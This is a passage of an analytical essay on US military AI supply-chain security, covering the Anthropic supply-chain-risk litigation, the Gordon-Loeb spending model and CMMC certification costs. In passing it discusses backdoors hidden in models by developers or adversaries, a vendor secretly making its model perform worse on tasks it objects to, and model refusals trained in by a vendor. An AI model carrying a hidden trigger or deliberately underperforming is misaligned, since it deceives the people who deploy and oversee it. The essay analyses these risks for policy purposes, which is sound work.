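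The Pentagon had also skipped safeguards. Michael wrote the risk assessment while negotiating with Anthropic, although the regulations assign the assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth did not discuss any less intrusive measure, such as buying from another supplier, in his letters to Congress. The government conceded that he had no legal power to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic.

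Lin doubted that the stated reasons were the real ones. Michael's memorandum was dated one business day after Hegseth announced the result. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close here" on a contract. Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model in sensitive areas. Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against protected speech and denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond. According to Mondaq, she rejected one claim, that President Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

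Her reasoning is weakest on the risk from future models. She relied partly on the Pentagon's ability to test each version before installing it. Those tests should catch a model that openly refuses to help with an autonomous weapon, but they might miss a backdoor hidden by the model's developer. However, any company that trains a model for the Pentagon could hide a backdoor, so this risk doesn't explain why Anthropic should be excluded and its rivals should not.

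### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the dissent

The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war.

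On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The decision depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the word implies bad intent because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously". Katsas held that it need not, and that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by deliberately training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's reasons. RedState quotes him as having "no reason to doubt" that the company did so with "noble intentions".

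He also found "ample support" for the Pentagon's fear that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage" when needed, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Anthropic could cause such a failure by enforcing its contract terms through training. Claude had refused some requests from government users, and the question about the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure what the model would do.

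This is compatible with the evidence in California that Anthropic could not technically enforce its limits on the Pentagon's use. The company can train the model before delivery to refuse requests, but it can't intervene in an installed model to stop a particular use. The one refusal that Lin's order describes is weak evidence about Claude Gov because it happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it.

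The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, and that the urgency of a war justified acting before the company could respond. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, recounts that the war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute. The firm criticizes the ruling and points out that the government kept using Claude Gov after declaring it a risk.

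Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress wrote the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and did not mean it for an American company that openly builds limits into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

The two rulings are compatible as readings of different laws, since one law requires an "adversary" and the other covers "any person". They are harder to reconcile on why the Pentagon acted. Hegseth's ultimatum was about the contract term and came two days before Amodei's public refusal, which suggests that a silent refusal might have had the same result. But Amodei had already published an essay and given an interview on these limits, and Michael counted the publicity against the company in his memorandum. The contract dispute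 could have started the process, and the publicity could have made the punishment harsher.

### What has happened since

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, with either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. The government opposed it on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly important legal question, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

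Courts rarely grant such requests, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling improve Anthropic's chances. Morse (2026) predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court will probably rehear the case, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small sample. The court had not announced a decision when his article appeared on 20 November.

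The same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said that Anthropic's terms rule out weapons development and battlefield management. RedState's account of the D.C. Circuit case, however, lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic allowed. Michael may have meant the ordinary commercial terms. If the Pentagon now objects to more than the two disputed limits, the original disagreement no longer fully explains the exclusion.

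### What contractors have to do now

Contractors can do business with Anthropic outside their Pentagon work, because the California court permanently blocked the wider ban. The section 4713 order still applies to their Pentagon work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Depending on their contracts, they may have to find out where they or their subcontractors use Anthropic's products for that work, report the use and end it.

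If the drone contractor's developers used Claude to write code for the vehicle detector, they would probably have to switch to another tool. It is less clear whether they would have to rewrite the code Claude had already produced. If the accounts department used Claude to check invoices, the contractor would need to ask a lawyer whether this use counted as part of the contract.

### What follows for other vendors

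Every company that trains a model decides what the model will and won't do. The drone contractor might train its detector to return no answer when an image is too blurred, or never to mark an ambulance as a target. The military would probably welcome both limits. Under the majority's reading, though, each is a deliberate change to how the product works, so "manipulate" no longer separates acceptable limits from dangerous ones. The distinction then depends on the other requirements, a real risk to national security and the lack of a less intrusive remedy, and judges defer heavily to the Pentagon on both.

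The CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, calls the result troubling for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the label of supply-chain risk would now cover a cloud company that threatened to cut off service over unpaid bills, or a logistics firm that refused to send staff to a war zone without protection. The cloud example is plausible, but the logistics one is a stretch because section 4713 protects information technology and the firm would be withholding people.

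The ruling could also affect how honest vendors are. Anthropic told the Pentagon exactly what it would not permit, and those limits became the grounds for excluding it. Another vendor with similar doubts might drop its limits or leave defence work. A less scrupulous vendor might secretly make its model perform worse at tasks the vendor objected to, which would be much harder to detect and much closer to sabotage.

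A vendor can reduce the Pentagon's worry without giving up every limit. It could list each refusal it has trained into the model, let the military test for others, and provide a copy that runs on the military's own machines. The military could then keep using that copy if the two were in a dispute. The vendor could still refuse to supply the next version, so the military would need a second supplier ready for anything essential.

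### One term for sabotage and disagreement

The best argument for treating sabotage and disagreement alike is that both can harm soldiers in the same way. If a targeting system fails in battle, it matters little to them whether an enemy corrupted the model or its maker trained it to refuse. Either kind of model could also reach the Pentagon through a subcontractor.

Sabotage and a disagreement over use call for different responses. After sabotage, the military has to treat every copy as suspect, warn other users and search for damage. None of this would help with a disagreement over use, because the buyer already knows what the supplier won't allow. It can choose another model for the disputed task and keep the first for everything else. A hidden backdoor would matter even to a contractor that uses Claude to look for bugs in a payroll system, but Anthropic's two limits have no obvious bearing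 on that work.

Other buyers also learn less from a label that covers both sabotage and a supplier's refusal of a contract term. An ally that learned the Pentagon had found a supplier's model sabotaged would want to remove it at once. With a shared label, the ally would first have to find out which problem the Pentagon meant, and could lose time in a real case of sabotage. Congress could avoid this by requiring the Pentagon to state whether it suspects tampering or fears losing a function it needs. In the second case, the exclusion could be limited to systems that need the function.

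## Does the threat from adversaries justify the cost?

Excluding suppliers, certifying them and checking their work all take money and time that a military could spend on something else. The threat easily justifies measures that take little of either, such as pinning packages and revoking leaked keys. Whether it justifies expensive measures depends on the system, because nobody knows how likely an attack on a military model is, and the harm could range from a nuisance to a lost battle.

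### The argument and its premises

The argument for making supply-chain security a defence priority has four premises:

1. Adversaries have a motive to attack military AI and the means to do it.
2. The supply chain gives them access that a direct attack does not.
3. The harm could be severe and could stay hidden until a crisis.
4. Defensive measures reduce the risk at an acceptable cost.

There is strong evidence that adversaries can attack through the software supply chain. Russian intelligence reached nine federal agencies through SolarWinds, and criminals with far fewer resources have repeatedly compromised AI packages. Adversaries' motive to spy is just as clear, but their motive to sabotage a military model is inferred from what they would gain, since nobody has publicly caught one trying.

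The second premise is well supported for ordinary software. An intruder who attacks a military network directly has to get past its defences, whereas one who hides malware in an update can rely on the military's own staff to install it, even on a network with no internet connection. Malware on such a network would have difficulty sending anything out, but a backdoored drone detector doesn't need to, because its trigger arrives through the camera. The evidence for this kind of backdoor comes from laboratory work.

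The third premise is mostly inference. Laboratory backdoors do survive ordinary tests, but the severity of the harm depends on how the military uses the system. If analysts recheck the drone frames, a missed truck may do little harm. The premise is also hard to test. If sabotage stays hidden until a crisis, a sabotaged force and an untouched one will look the same in peacetime, so years without an incident are little evidence either way. Someone who wants a bigger budget could make the same argument about almost any threat.

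The measures in the fourth premise vary widely in quality. Pinning package versions and waiting briefly before installing new ones would probably have kept out the malicious LiteLLM releases, at almost no cost. Backdoor scanners are much less reliable, and estimates of the price of certification differ by a factor of more than five.

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that some spending on supply-chain security is worthwhile. Calling it a priority also requires showing that the next million dollars would do more good there than on, say, air defence. That comparison requires an estimate of how likely an attack is, and nobody has a good one.

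### Tampering and theft need separate arguments

In section 1513 of the 2026 defence act, the US Congress listed tampering and theft as separate risks for the Pentagon's AI security framework to cover. The argument about whether the threat justifies the cost differs for each.

| | Tampering | Theft followed by the adversary's own use |
|---|---|---|
| What the adversary gains | The system fails when it chooses | A working model, and a copy to search for blind spots |
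| Best evidence | Laboratory backdoors and attacks on packages | A long record of espionage, and stolen credentials |
| When the harm comes | Possibly years later | From the theft onwards, fading as the model ages |
| Main measures | Pinned hashes, build records, a second labeller | Fewer copies, encryption, limits on access |
| Response | Withdraw every copy and trace the source | Retrain, so that the stolen copy reveals less |

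For theft, the first premise hardly needs defending, but the third is weaker, at least for a small model. A state could train its own vehicle detector from public photographs, so stealing the contractor's would save it little. The greater harm is that the state could test its camouflage on the stolen copy. If it stole a frontier model, the savings alone could be enormous.

CMMC, the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification scheme, mainly addresses theft, while build records mainly address tampering. A few measures, such as short-lived keys and tight limits on access to the build service, help with both. A contractor with little money should probably fund those first.

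### The Gordon-Loeb model

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland published the best-known model of how much to spend on security in 2002. A company would lose L in a successful attack, which has probability v if the company spends nothing more. Its expected loss is v × L. Spending z lowers the probability to S(z), and the company chooses the z that minimises

z + S(z) · L.

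It should keep spending until one more dollar lowers the expected loss by exactly one dollar. Gordon and Loeb assumed that each dollar helps less than the one before and that no amount removes the risk entirely. They worked out two families of S. In one of them, every extra dollar cuts the remaining risk by the same percentage:

S(z) = v · e^(−kz).

A larger k means a more effective measure. Setting the derivative of the total cost to zero gives the best spending,

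z* = ln(k · v · L) / k.

Dividing by v · L gives this as a share of the expected loss. If x stands for k · v · L, the share is ln(x) / x, which peaks at 1/e, or about 37%, when x equals e (about 2.72). The share for the other family never exceeds that figure either. Under these assumptions, a company should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss, and should often spend much less.

Suppose the drone contractor faces a 10% chance of a $50 million loss over the life of its contract. The expected loss is $5 million and the ceiling is about $1.84 million. The best amount depends on how well the money works:

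| Cut in risk from the first $1 million | Best spending | Remaining risk | Remaining expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | Nothing | 10% | $5 million |
| 42% | $1.84 million | 3.7% | $1.84 million |
| 86% | $1.15 million | 1% | $0.5 million |

In the first row, the contractor should spend nothing despite an expected loss of $5 million, because spending $1 million would prevent only about $0.9 million of that loss. A scanner that the attacker has learned to evade is no more effective than the measures in this row, and may be less so. The contractor should spend less in the third row than in the second because the measures work so well that further spending soon costs more than the loss it prevents.

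### Why war strains the model

The $50 million is the contractor's loss, perhaps from a cancelled contract and a ruined reputation. If the detector fails in battle, the military's loss could be far greater. A contractor that considers only its own loss will spend too little on security, which is the usual economic reason for having rules.

The military's loss is also hard to express in dollars. Governments put a price on lives when they write road-safety rules, but they have no comparable figure for losing a battle. The model also treats a 10% chance of losing $50 million as no worse than a certain loss of $5 million. A military might reasonably pay extra to avoid the rare disaster, especially if every copy of the detector has the same backdoor and they all fail on the same day.

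An adversary who adapts poses a more serious problem. Suppose the contractor's 10% risk comes from one adversary who could attack through either the packages or the labelling firm. If the adversary had already picked one at random, securing the packages would halve the risk. If it checks the defences before choosing, it will attack through the labelling firm instead, and the risk will stay at 10% until the contractor has secured both. Spending then reduces the risk only once it covers both routes, whereas Gordon and Loeb assumed that the first dollars reduce risk the most. If securing both cost $4 million and removed the whole risk, the contractor should pay it, even though that is 80% of the expected loss.

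Adaptation by adversaries can also make security spending look better than it is. An adversary who gives up on this contractor may attack a less careful one, so spending that makes this contractor safer may not make the military safer.

The 10% is also invented. At 1%, the ceiling would be about $184,000, which might pay for one engineer. The model is still useful for checking whether a budget is consistent with what its supporters say they believe. Someone who wants to spend $1.8 million to protect against a $50 million loss has to either believe the risk is at least 10% or explain which of the model's assumptions fails.

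### The case for speed

Delay also carries risks, and the Pentagon's leadership thinks they are greater than the risks of moving quickly. In the Department of War's "AI-first" strategy of January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He described military AI as a race in which the side that learns and updates faster wins. He wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release and made this a primary criterion for buying models. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. In a speech, Hegseth said the Pentagon now treats barriers to testing and to permission to operate as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

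The board could presumably waive much of the Pentagon's own software instruction, including the evidence required before software can run. It could not waive section 1513, but that section requires the Pentagon to weigh the downsides of slowing AI down. The Pentagon must also make the trade-offs between competing requirements transparent, as far as feasible.

In an invented example, the detector is worth $1 million a week to the military, and a four-week check would halve a 10% risk of a $50 million loss. The check would prevent $2.5 million in expected losses but cost $4 million in delay, so it wouldn't be worth doing. It would be worth doing if testers ran it alongside other tests and it added only one week. Hegseth told officials to judge risks as though the country were at war. But war raises both the cost of delay and the expected loss, since soldiers need the detector more and the enemy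 has more reason to trigger a backdoor. If both rose fivefold, the answer would be the same.

Much of the delay comes from a shortage of staff. Reviewing the contractor's 300 packages takes 260 hours, which is too long for one person to finish within the 30 days, but two people could do it in just over three weeks. Checking hashes and signatures takes minutes. The 30-day target mostly conflicts with slow work such as independent attempts to break the model, which is also the work most likely to find something unexpected in a new frontier model.

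The law firm Holland & Knight, in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, expects speed and measurable performance to count for more than checklists when the Pentagon chooses suppliers, though it thinks strict cybersecurity demands will probably continue. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, argues in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (2025) that Congress is trying to reduce AI's security risks while pushing the Pentagon to depend more, and sooner, on the companies that create those risks.

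### What compliance costs

The best cost figures are for CMMC, although it covers all kinds of suppliers. According to GAO, the Pentagon estimated the total cost at about $4.0 billion a year, or $4.2 billion with a lower discount rate. The Pentagon expected the rule to affect more than 337,000 contractors and subcontractors, nearly 230,000 of them small, as Faegre Drinker's *Department of Defense Publishes Final Rule to Implement and Enforce Cybersecurity Standards* reports.

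Cost estimates for a single small firm vary widely. The Pentagon estimated that a Level 2 certificate from an outside assessor would cost about $105,000 over three years. The Small Business Administration (SBA), which represents small firms within the government, put the cost at $593,800, or $388,600 for a firm that may assess itself, according to PilieroMazza's *SBA Commends DoW CMMC Suspension*. At a House hearing on 18 November 2026, the head of a five-person company said it had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, the assessor and any repairs, or about $40,000 per employee (MeriTalk, *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*).

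Part of the gap comes from people counting different things. CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* points out that some critics confuse the price of an assessment with the larger cost of meeting the standards. A firm that assesses itself pays no outside assessor, so most of the SBA's $388,600 must be for something else, presumably staff time and the security measures that contracts have required since 2017.

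The probability of loss needed to stay under the Gordon-Loeb ceiling depends heavily on the cost estimate. A cost of $593,800 requires an expected loss of at least $1.6 million, equivalent to a 3.2% chance of losing $50 million. A cost of $105,000 requires about a 0.6% chance of the same loss.

The Pentagon sided with the critics. Outside certification was due to become a common contract condition on 10 November 2026, but on 13 July the Pentagon suspended that step and ordered a 60-day review (Department of War, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom*, 2026). In September it told contracting officers to remove requirements for outside assessments. Firms must still protect sensitive information, meet the same NIST standard and assess themselves, and the government will inspect some of them. The drone contractor would therefore normally assess itself now, unless a larger company it works for requires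 a certificate.

Another reason, besides cost, was that there were too few assessors to meet the deadline, according to the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies (Department of War, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, 2026). In May there were 103 authorised assessment companies for about 100,000 firms, and one executive estimated that roughly 1% of those firms had a certificate (Host, *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, 2026). To certify the rest by November, each assessment company would have had to certify about five firms a day.

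The review received more than 1,100 responses, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Most presumably came from people who pay for compliance or sell it. By late October the review's task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), but outside certification had not resumed.

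The pause also makes the plans for AI less certain, because the Pentagon is now rewriting CMMC, which the AI framework is supposed to extend. In May, National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026) predicted that section 1513 would produce an equivalent of CMMC for AI security and advised contractors not to wait.

### Is the threat inflated?

Jerry Brito and Tate Watkins of George Mason University made the classic version of this objection in *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (2011). They argued that officials and contractors were warning of cyber disasters without publishing evidence, and compared these warnings to the claims that preceded the Iraq war. They also feared the growth of an industry that profits from such warnings.

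Many people have a stake in this threat being taken seriously. Security firms that report attacks on AI packages often sell the scanners that detect them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, lobbied for section 1513 and says the section "closes a dangerous gap". A government can also use security claims against a company it is quarrelling with, as a California judge found in the Anthropic dispute.

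But Brito and Watkins wrote before SolarWinds, and the public evidence is now much better. Anyone could download the malicious LiteLLM packages and see what they did. Some people who would gain by playing down the threat still take it seriously. Lyndon Lattie, whose five-person company got the $200,000 quote, told the House hearing that "the threat is real" and opposed lowering the standard. The objection still applies to claims that outsiders can't check, such as unsourced statements about poisoned military data. Publishing even one case of such poisoning, with the victim's name removed, would answer the objection better than another warning.

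Security rules may also shut out competitors without anyone intending it. Alex Major, a lawyer who advises defence contractors, told Reuters that certification could inadvertently reduce competition among smaller suppliers (report carried by CNA as *New cybersecurity rules for US defense industry create barrier for some small*). Since much of the cost is fixed, a large company may benefit from a rule even if it didn't ask for it.

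### Do the rules drive small firms away?

SBA head Kelly Loeffler called CMMC "an untenable barrier" that was pushing small firms out of defence work (SBA press release, 2026). Michael Duffey, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, and the Aerospace Industries Association make much the same argument.

If they are right, part of the loss is in security. Three aerospace companies told Reuters that they each had a handful of suppliers who would refuse to comply with the stricter requirements. The head of another company, the only source of a part for a US fighter, didn't know what his suppliers would do. A rule that protects drawings of a part but drives away its only maker weakens the supply chain. The same could happen in AI if a specialised labelling firm decided that working with military images wasn't worth the trouble.

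The evidence that many firms are actually leaving is weak. Most of it comes from firms that say they are considering leaving, which they can say without committing to anything while the government is reconsidering a rule. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a Redspin survey in which 78.2% of respondents already had an outside Level 2 certificate or were still working towards certification despite the pause. But Redspin sells assessments, and a survey of current contractors excludes those that have left.

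Lattie's answer was to "aim the bar at the information that matters". Witnesses at the hearing complained that the military marks too much information as sensitive, so suppliers must protect whole packages of data because of a few items. Two of them proposed secure online workspaces where suppliers could use sensitive data without storing it. This would suit the drone contractor well, because its labellers could draw boxes on frames that never leave the contractor's system. That would lower the labelling firm's costs and make the frames harder to steal.

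### Does paperwork displace security?

Duffey told reporters that industry was "drowning in peacetime paperwork". Davies wants less emphasis on assessments that describe a firm on a single day. Even Redspin, which earns money from assessments, asked the Pentagon to judge whether controls work rather than how well firms document them (Redspin's *Reforming CMMC RFI*). Toh similarly fears that safeguards for AI in intelligence agencies could become "another box-checking exercise" unless someone turns words like "safety" into concrete specifications.

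The objection is right that teams often produce SBOMs nobody reads. An unread SBOM provides no protection, and an engineer who spends a week formatting one could have used that time to revoke old keys.

However, the Pentagon has replaced outside assessments largely with self-assessments, which have a poor record. *The CMMC readiness gap* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary based on dozens of reviews of small and mid-sized suppliers, found that firms scored themselves on average 133 points higher than the evidence supported. The scale runs from −203 to 110, so a typical firm that claimed a perfect score would have earned about −23. Firms that ask for such a review may be worse prepared than most, but self-assessment would be a weak check even if the gap were half as large.

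Missing documents can also indicate weak security. The Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) reports that two related aerospace contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed in November 2026 to pay $13 million to settle allegations of false claims about their cybersecurity. Prosecutors alleged more than bad paperwork, including that the companies had failed to put required protections in place and had stored sensitive engineering files with a cloud provider without ensuring that it met the security requirements. They did not point to a specific breach, and the settlement doesn't prove the allegations.

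The Pentagon requested comments on which controls impose the greatest burden for limited security improvement (Holland & Knight, 2026). This is the right question, but contractors know much more about the burden than about the improvement. The Pentagon could learn more by hiring testers to attack a random sample of certified and uncertified firms and comparing how often they get into each group. If certification made no difference, the critics would be right.

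### A secure system can still be put to a bad use

Securing an AI system keeps it under its owner's control but doesn't settle whether the owner should be using it. Toh supports the new security duties in section 1513 but notes that they do not cover the privacy risk that intelligence and defence agencies, or an adversary with access to a company's model, could reconstruct personal data used to train it. Anthropic's two disputed limits, on surveillance and autonomous weapons, were also about what the owner does with a working model.

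Someone who thinks a particular system should not exist has no reason to support spending that makes it more reliable, because a well-secured surveillance system, for example, may do more harm than one that keeps breaking down.

Supporters of security can reply that it makes responsibility clearer. If the drone detector marks an ambulance as a target, investigators need to know whether an enemy tampered with it, the contractor trained it badly or an officer ignored its limits. Good records of the model, its data and its changes help them find out, but only if someone outside the chain of command can see those records. The supply-chain rules don't guarantee that.

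The reply also doesn't answer the objection's main point. The four premises justify protecting a system only if the military ought to be using it, and no hash, certificate or build record can show whether it should. A defence ministry has to decide this separately, preferably before it pays for the security, because a system that has cost millions to protect is harder to give up.
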